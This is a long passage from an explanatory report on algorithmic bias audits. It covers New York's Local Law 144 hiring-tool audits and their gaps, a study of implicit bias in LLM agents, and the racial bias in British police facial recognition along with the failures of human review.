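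Galdón-Clavell proposes continuous monitoring, in which the deployer tracks each group's results at every stage and investigates when a gap passes a set limit. Barcelona Activa had about 8,300 entries a month. If half concerned women and the entries were independent, a monthly check would detect a gap between shortlisting rates of 10% for men and 8% for women about 90% of the time.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, a fair process has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row before responding would cut that chance to under 3%, but it would also delay the agency's response to real problems. Monitoring would do little for the smallest groups. The 285 non-binary entries amount to fewer than five a month, so somebody would have to read those files individually.

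### Who acts on the findings

None of these auditors could order changes. The companies Raji and Buolamwini audited had reputations to protect, and the health-care developer chose to cooperate. Publicity can also lead a public body to act. Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model after Lighthouse Reports published evidence that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. But people hear more about audits that lead to changes, so these cases probably make audits seem to succeed more often than they do.

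Galdón-Clavell's paper recommends steps to Barcelona Activa, such as recording search terms and reviewing job requirements for bias, but reports no changes in response.

Amsterdam could act on its results because the city owned the model, but the people the model would have affected had much less power. The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to remove age and some other variables. In March 2022 it also asked the city to abandon the project, but the city continued for another 20 months. Auditing the model also did not oblige the city to do anything about the caseworkers' process, which the council's members had always considered discriminatory as well, according to Anke van der Vliet, one of those members.

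The public record was not fully updated either. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it does not mention what happened in the live trial.

### Auditing AI agents

Each of these systems made one kind of decision that an auditor could count. AI agents built on large language models are harder to audit because they make many small choices while completing a task. An agent booking a trip might choose a cheaper flight with two stops because of an assumption about what its user can afford, and the user may never learn that a direct flight was available.

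Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for implicit bias in everyday decisions. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had a language model write a situation with two reasonable options for each activity. In one, a child had a fever and the options were to give medicine or call a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group and chose an option as each person. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the groups chose an option.

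The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or politics, and found 506 cases of bias. For example, in 20 situations with a formal and an informal way to communicate, the model chose the formal one for 39.9% of Native American and Pacific Islander characters and 57.4% of white, Black and Asian characters.

The total of 506 does not show how common bias is. When a situation revealed no significant difference, the researchers could have the model write another, up to three more times. With four chances at a 5% significance level, as many as 150 of the 804 combinations could show a significant difference by chance even if the model had no bias. The researchers acknowledge that they were looking for cases of bias, not estimating its rate. The model was also acting as members of each group, which is different from judging them as job applicants.

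To help decide which of the 506 cases to investigate first, the researchers showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of them and asked which case in each pair deserved priority. Participants tended to choose cases with high stakes, cases that affected many people, and cases in which the model had made the same choice for every member of a group. The size of the gap mattered less. A case about a job interview ranked first and one about bedtime reading ranked last.

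The participants sometimes let a bias pass because it matched their own expectations. In one case, the model made female characters more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another thought it realistic. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, an exploratory result suggested the opposite, that people might notice a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. The tasks were very different, so both could be true. But if auditors let a crowd choose which biases to investigate, they should also check some cases the crowd considers normal.

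## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to get a bias audit every year and publish the results, whereas Barcelona and Amsterdam agreed to let outsiders examine their own systems. According to Wright, Muenster and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. By November 2024, researchers had found only 44 published reports after hundreds of hours of searching. One reason for the low number is that the law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them.

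### What employers must do

*Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that screen candidates for a job or a promotion in the city. To be covered, a tool must use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, which must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that screening at any stage counts, but that looking for people who have not yet applied does not. A New York employer would therefore not need an audit to use an algorithm like Jobindex's, which recommends people to contact.

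An employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, even if the vendor arranges the audit. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants.

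The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the groups' rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their group was unknown. At least ten business days before using a tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use one and what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require employers to provide one, so candidates gain no right to human review.

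The rule doesn't set a ratio below which a tool fails. In one of its examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" places 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but the department does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

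The scoring rate can also hide a gap between men and women. In the earlier example of three employers with the same tool, half the men and half the women scored above 60, so 60 was the median. Under the New York rule, all three employers would report a ratio of 1.0, including the one whose cut-off of 80 gave women a ratio of 0.6.

### How a recruiter can take a tool outside the law

A tool meets the rule's definition of "substantially assist or replace", and is therefore covered, if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

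If the company with the CV-scoring tool gives 40% of the weight to the score and 30% each to experience and education, it needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30%, raises the other two to 35% each and lets a recruiter make the choice, it no longer needs one, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

A score with a low weight can still decide who gets an interview. If several applicants have the same experience and education, like the evenly matched candidates in the University of Washington experiment, only the score separates them.

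Few recruiters work with explicit percentages. A recruiter who glances at a score and then reads the CV may not know how much the score influenced her, and an outsider cannot tell. But whether the law applies depends on how much influence the employer says the score had. An employer can therefore use the presence of a human reviewer as a reason not to audit the tool, even if the reviewer usually follows it.

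The exemption is narrower than some employers seem to think. If a tool rejects applicants before anybody reads their CVs, the company relies on the output alone at that stage and needs an audit, even if recruiters choose freely among the remaining applicants. Wright and colleagues found employers stating that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that is not enough to exempt them.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

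In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

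These numbers do not show that most employers were breaking the law. When outsiders find no audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit on an obscure page, or paid for one and kept it private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such an employer is complying, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

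The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 of them, but 6% if it covered 300. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But the search was a fair test of whether applicants can use the information. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without success, and none of the 13 different reports included enough explanation of its figures to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

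Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, with each day of use counted as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the person suing. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

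### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team found newer reports from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the remaining employers may have stopped using their tools, and some may have missed the yearly deadline.

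Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. The rest didn't make the source of their data clear. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records, but the department has set no standards for it. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

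Real records can mislead too, because an audit may pool them from many companies and different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose other companies supply records of 9,900 men and 9,900 women, and advanced half of each group. Another employer adds records of 100 men and 100 women, of whom it advanced 50 men and 25 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5 at that employer but 0.995 in the pooled data.

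The calculations also contained mistakes or odd choices. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the rule divides every group's rate by the highest. Gerchick and colleagues mostly attribute this to disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Companies could use even poor audits as publicity. One auditor gave tools "passed" verdicts when most applicants' sex or race was missing from the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

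### Applicants with no recorded sex or race

Some demographic data was missing from 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants whose demographic group was unknown outnumbered the rest. The department does not let auditors fill the gap by inferring people's sex or race, the way Kaya and Bogers used first names at Jobindex.

Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing applicants could change each result. Suppose a group has A known applicants, the tool selected S of them, and another x applicants have no recorded group. If k of those x people really belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate is S / (A + k). This is lowest when k = x. If the tool selected all k, the rate is (S + k) / (A + k), which is highest when k = x. So the true rate must lie between two limits:

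S / (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) / (A + x)

If the published selection rate of the most selected group is correct, dividing both limits by that rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the first example in the department's rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.98. Another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If all 250 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 555 / 1,431, or 38.8%, and the ratio would be 0.81. If the tool selected all 250 women, the ratio would be 1.17.

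The range is wider for smaller groups. The same tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The table shows the effect of the 250 missing people, assuming their sex and race are both unknown.

| Group | Published ratio | Range if all 250 belong to the group | Range if the group has its usual share of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
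| Black applicants, compared with white | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |

The last column assumes that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others, a milder assumption that Gerchick and colleagues also tried. Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% could be below 0.8 under the milder assumption. Neither figure estimates how many tools are biased. Both lower limits are calculated as if the tool rejected every missing person in the group, which is unlikely.

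An employer could easily narrow these ranges, because it knows whether the tool selected each of the 250 people even though it does not know their race. If the tool selected 120 of them, at most 130 could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for applicants whose demographic group is unknown, but New York requires only the number of such applicants.

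### Do most audits pass the four-fifths rule?

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than individual ratios.

An audit that reports every category has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the two combined. If each ratio had a chance of 9 in 386 of being below 0.8, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

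1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 0.42

So even if about 98% of ratios are above the threshold, around four in ten audits could contain at least one ratio below it. Gerchick and colleagues also used a larger and later sample, so the figures need not match exactly.

A misquoted figure has added to the confusion. Wright and colleagues write that 96% of "published audit reports" had ratios above 0.8. That cannot be right for 13 reports, because 12 of them would be 92% and all 13 would be 100%. Gerchick and colleagues cite the same figure as 96% of ratios, but nine of the 386 ratios were low, which leaves 97.7%.

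A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex combined, where some groups are very small. In the department's first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Even if the tool gave these women the same chance of selection as white men, the most selected group, a group of 17 would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

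The rule would let the auditor omit that ratio because these women make up less than 2% of the applicants. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

In 41% of the results with a ratio below 0.8, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

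### What the city's own checks missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the report as calling that enforcement "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

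Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. One company could have several problems, so the finding does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which probably explains much of the difference.

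The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published something. Neither review shows how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

For those employers, the department relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to test this, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never told them it was using one. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

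The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on them, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt nevertheless advise employers to expect more structured enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

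The department's approach has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI plans emphasised enforcing existing laws. The most useful step for Local Law 144 would be to question employers that have published nothing about which tools they use and what recruiters do with the scores.

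### A weak law, weak enforcement or a weak method?

Most of these failures come from the law and how the city enforced it. The council could extend the law to more tools, the department could collect the reports, and either could ban random test data, all with existing auditing methods. In the face-analysis audits described in the previous section, Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own test and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, has some choice over the data, and can often keep the result private with little risk.

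Better enforcement alone would not be enough, because the more basic fault is the law's wording. Even an inspector who visited every employer would have to accept a company's claim that the score counted for slightly less than experience, unless the company's records showed otherwise.

Some difficulties would remain under any law. Applicants can decline to state their race, and some groups are too small for reliable ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite census figures showing that Native American women are about 0.11% of New York's population. If applicants matched the population, an audit of 10,000 people would include about 11 of them. Pooling records from many employers produces larger groups but hides what each employer does. An audit of the tool alone also leaves out what recruiters do with its output.

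The studies also do not show whether hiring in the city became more or less fair. Wright and colleagues think nobody can tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. To find out, researchers would need employers' selection rates before and after their first audit, and those of similar employers outside the city. New York's experience is therefore a strong reason not to copy this law, but it gives little reason to reject compulsory audits in general.

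The law has defenders, including some of its critics. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for complying with it, call it an important step towards standard independent audits. Wright and colleagues believe it is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need a tool. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

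They also accept that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on their tools. But relying less on the tools makes hiring fairer only if the recruiters are less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish recruiters' selection rates. An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.7 for women cannot tell whether a recruiter would treat her better or worse.

### Proposed repairs

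The most important proposal, from Wright and colleagues, is to require audits of any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The company in the earlier example would then need an audit whether its score counted for 40% or 30%. Some employers would have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions, but they could share the cost by using the same audit, as employers do now.

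Both research teams want a public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and to keep old audits available. If the law's coverage were wider, registration would largely solve the problem of null compliance, because using an unregistered scoring tool would be a clear violation, though the city would still have to discover that the employer was using it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators randomly select a small share of audited systems and run them together with the developers and auditors, to check that the data matches the real system.

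They also want audits to use only data from the past 12 months of hiring in New York, and to report on groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Both ideas are sensible, but they conflict because a shorter period and a smaller area would leave even fewer people in groups already too small to measure well. An auditor could instead report the past year for large groups and several years for small ones, with a range showing how uncertain each ratio is. For scoring tools, Gerchick and colleagues would add results across the whole range of scores, so that a gap at a cut-off of 80 would show up even if there was none at the median. They would also include characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy.

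Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum permissible impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. But an audit can include up to 23 ratios, so many even-handed tools would fail by chance. It would be better for a low ratio to trigger a larger test than an automatic ban. A minimum would also give employers another reason to hide bad results, so it would make sense only with compulsory registration.

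Another possibility is a "safe harbour", which would protect employers from being sued over what they publish. That might produce more honest audits, but it would take evidence away from applicants who have suffered discrimination. The city could not grant full protection, because federal law would still apply. A narrower safe harbour in state or federal law could protect employers for a few months while they repaired the tool, but only if they published the original result.

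Finally, Wright and colleagues would also require employers to report results for the alternative to the tool. If a company had to publish selection rates and impact ratios for its recruiters' decisions as well as the tool's, it could no longer avoid measurement by putting a recruiter in charge.

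## British police facial recognition, where testing and human review were both in place

British police who search for suspects with facial recognition had both human review and testing. Trained staff were supposed to check every match, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested how often the software was wrong for different groups. The laboratory found that the software was far more likely to pick out the wrong person when the suspect was Black or Asian than when the suspect was white. Police chiefs knew about the bias by September 2024. They raised the setting that controls it but reversed the change a month later. In November 2026, inspectors reported that some investigators were not checking matches properly.

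### From a photo to a list of faces

Suppose a camera films a burglar. A trained operator uploads a still to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests. Software from the company Cognitec scores each photo for its similarity to the burglar's face and returns only those that reach a set score, called the match threshold. The operator compares these with the still by eye and sends any match she accepts to the investigating officer. The officer should examine the match again and look for other evidence before acting, because police are meant to treat a match as a lead and not as proof.

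The threshold determines which people the search returns. Suppose the burglar's own custody photo scores only 70 because the film is blurred, and the two most similar strangers score 66 and 62. A threshold of 60 returns all three people, a threshold of 68 returns only the burglar, and a threshold of 75 returns nobody. If the burglar has never been in custody, a threshold of 60 returns only the two strangers.

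The false positive identification rate measures mistakes of that last kind. As NIST, the American standards institute, explains, testers search for people who they know are not in the database and count how many searches return anybody at all:

false positive identification rate = searches that return at least one face / all searches for people not in the database

Lowering the threshold finds more of the right people but raises this rate.

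### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full account of the tests. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes its results at a lower threshold.

| Person searched for | False positive identification rate | Searches returning a wrong face, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
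| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Darker-skinned women had the worst results, as in the early audits of face-analysis products. The 5.5% average for Black people doesn't show this, and it depends on the share of women in the test. Given the separate rates for men and women, slightly more than half of the Black people tested must have been women to produce that average. If 85% of Black suspects in real searches were men, the average would be about 1.8%, and Black women would account for only 15% of those searches but four-fifths of the wrong results.

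The chance that a particular match is wrong also depends on how many of the suspects are in the database, so these rates alone do not give it. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, 300 of whom have a custody photo, and the software finds 99% of those 300. It returns the right person in 297 searches. In the other 700, it returns only strangers about 69 times, so 19% of the searches that produce a result show only the wrong people. If only 100 of the women had a custody photo, that share would be 47%. An operator looking at a list of faces does not know what share of the people searched for have a custody photo.

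The Home Office, the government department that bought the software, reported that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. It was vaguer about the bias, saying that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. The summary did not convey that the rate of wrong inclusions for Black people could be more than 100 times the rate for white people.

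### Who knew, and when

Signs of bias appeared before the laboratory's tests. Police have searched custody photos with facial recognition for more than a decade, and upgraded the software in 2021. The Home Office tested the upgraded software the following year and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. The government commissioned the independent tests in winter 2023.

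Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to trace how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

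The public did not learn about the bias until 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the results. Police were running more than 20,000 searches a month, so they had probably run about 300,000 more by then. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

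So the test worked as a measurement but had little effect on searches for more than a year. The people who received the results would lose leads by acting on them, and no outsider knew enough to object.

The finding may still have influenced the decision to buy new software, since the Home Office had commissioned the tests partly to guide future spending. It had already chosen a replacement when it published the results. It also said on publication that it had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches, and that police had reissued their training and guidance.

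### The argument for the lower threshold

The police had a serious reason for wanting the lower threshold. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14% after the change. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of limited use. If most of the lost matches were correct, the higher threshold would have let many offenders escape identification.

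The laboratory's rates partly support this view. Even if every search had the 5.5% rate for Black people, at most five or six searches in 100 would return only the wrong people. The higher threshold removed the results from 42 searches in 100, so most of the lost results would have included the right person.

But real searches may produce more errors than the tests did. If the laboratory's database had fewer than 19 million photos, it contained fewer strangers who might resemble the suspect. Police also upload worse images than a laboratory might choose. The figures of 56% and 14% count searches that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. To judge the trade-off, the police needed to know how many of the lost leads would have identified an offender and how many would have led officers to the wrong person, broken down by race and sex.

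The police also had options other than a high or a low threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the laboratory had tested version 5.5, while Cognitec was selling version 5.9 by 2025. Cognitec's representative said the newer version's algorithm further improved on one the company had submitted for testing in 2024. Upgrading might have reduced the bias while losing fewer leads than a higher threshold would, although the police would have had to test the new version first.

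### "Human involvement in every step"

The Home Office's defence was that people checked the software's results. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process" and that police took no further action until trained officers had carefully reviewed the results. The department wrote in its summary that these manual safeguards had always been in place and reduced the risk that police would investigate the wrong person.

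Reviewers probably did reduce the number of people wrongly suspected, but a general reduction would not remove the bias. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten wrong faces, whatever the suspect's race, the share of searches that lead police to the wrong person would fall from 5.5% to 0.55% for Black suspects and from 0.04% to 0.004% for white suspects. Far fewer people would be wrongly suspected, but the rate for Black suspects would still be about 140 times as high. To bring it down to the 0.04% shown in the table for white suspects, reviewers would have to reject more than 99% of the wrong faces returned in searches for Black suspects. These faces would be very hard to rule out, because the software has already searched millions of photos for the people who look most like the suspect.

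Operators also could not easily have discovered the bias themselves. Suppose an operator searches for five Black women in a year, none of whom is in the database. Even at the 9.9% rate, there is a 59% chance (0.901⁵) that the operator never sees a wrong face. If one does appear and the operator correctly rejects it, there is no particular reason to report it. The laboratory could see the pattern because it knew who was in its test database.

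According to the chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but that is weak evidence that none had occurred. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that South Wales Police paid damages that month to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. Somebody had picked him out even though he appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches. The search may have used a different database, so the documents could still be accurate, but the case shows that a person can choose the wrong face without simply accepting the software's first suggestion.

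### An arrest in Southampton

In January 2026, a month after the Home Office described its safeguards, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, had never been to Milton Keynes and was working at the time of the burglary, but the arresting officers were not interested. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers from Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, interviewed him. They showed him a picture of the suspect, and when he asked whether it looked like him, they laughed at how little it did.

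Choudhury learned that facial recognition had flagged him only after he complained. His photo was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect. The police had released him without charge.

Thames Valley Police accepted that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. The force was defending itself by citing the same human check that had failed to stop the mistake. This case fits Green's objection that human review can legitimise a flawed tool.

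Officers could have prevented the arrest without being better at comparing faces. His employer could probably have told them where he was at the time, and a phone call would have cost less than sending officers to arrest and interview him. The same is true of an American case described in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6. Investigators, like Allegheny County's call screeners, can use information the software lacks, but they have to look for it and be willing to drop a suspect because of it.

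### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises them from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and so took inappropriate action.

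This may be partly automation bias, but that term does not quite describe an investigator who has never learned what a match means. An investigator who thinks a match is evidence may believe he is following procedure when he makes an arrest. The official defence had described two reviewers, an operator and an investigator. The Home Office said that the College of Policing, the professional body for police, trained everyone who used the database. But the inspectors' most serious criticism concerned investigators, who can receive a match from an operator without using the database themselves. Training operators therefore did not guarantee that investigators understood the result.

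Some operators also made the results less reliable by uploading blurred images or images with several faces. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell a blurred face from its lookalikes, so refusing to run the search is the better safeguard.

The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office and police chiefs had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites inspectorate figures showing that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Only 14% had done so under the higher threshold in 2024. Unless the newer figure covers very different searches, most forces were probably still using a low threshold.

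Poor records make any of these failures harder to trace. CaraComp reports that inspectors found records missing, which means a person could become a suspect without anyone being able to check why. The ICO had already found similar problems in its audits of police forces in 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO asked for clearer records, better training and staff who understood their responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied less well when searching stored images than when using live cameras. In Scotland, a review described in FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* recommended that the national force find out what training its staff needed for these searches.

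Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, responded that the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on the technology, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the inspectors had found investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia and expected to introduce it in 2026. The laboratory tested this one before police began using it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests says that, at some settings, the algorithm is highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between groups.

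The threshold matters as much for the new algorithm as it did for the old software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) examines differences between groups in false positives at thresholds below 3052 and in correct identifications at thresholds above 3981. If the threshold is too low, some groups face more wrong matches, and if it is too high, the software gets worse at finding offenders from some groups. The Home Office plans to use the tests to recommend a threshold and to monitor the results. But police can consider changing it later "as a matter of operational policy", which would leave the decision with the same people who reversed the higher threshold in 2024.

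It would be safer to publish the threshold and require anyone who wants to lower it to first publish the expected error rates for each group. Parliament could assign enforcement to the independent watchdog that the government promised in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

A test can also find "no significant variation" when a real difference exists. If it made 1,000 searches for each of two groups and returned a wrong face once for one group and four times for the other, the fourfold difference would not be statistically significant. At rates that low, any remaining bias would harm far fewer people than the old software's did, but only a larger test could show whether any remained.

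Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would not make the whole process fair, because it can match only people whose photos are in the database. If 10% of the Black men in a town and 5% of the white men have a custody photo, an innocent Black man is twice as likely to be at risk of a wrong match. Choudhury was at risk because of an earlier police mistake. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photos of people released without charge, and in 2026 the inspectors still found photos that forces should have deleted. Deleting them would protect people from wrong matches whichever algorithm the police use.

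### How often does review fail?

None of this shows how often reviewers let a wrong match through. The inspectors described "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", which are not rates. Journalists and lawyers hear about people like Choudhury, but not about people whose wrong matches were rejected by operators, because those people never found out. Operators may have stopped thousands of mistakes. No force searched without human review, or kept the higher threshold for long, so there is nothing to compare the results with.

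The case is also only moderately good evidence about training. Investigators who did not know what a match meant needed to be told, but the officers who ignored Choudhury's explanation may have known the rules and wanted a quick result. Fear of blame, workload and pressure for arrests could produce the same behaviour. The findings on police facial recognition also may not apply to hiring, where a recruiter usually has nothing like an alibi to check.

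Police could test their reviewers as the laboratory tested the software. They could send operators images of volunteers, some with a photo in a test database and some without, and record how often operators accept the wrong face for each demographic group. Investigators could receive practice cases containing a wrong match and details that rule the person out, such as height or a work rota. Comparing investigators who had received new training with those who had not yet received it would show whether the training helped.

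## What laws now require of each check

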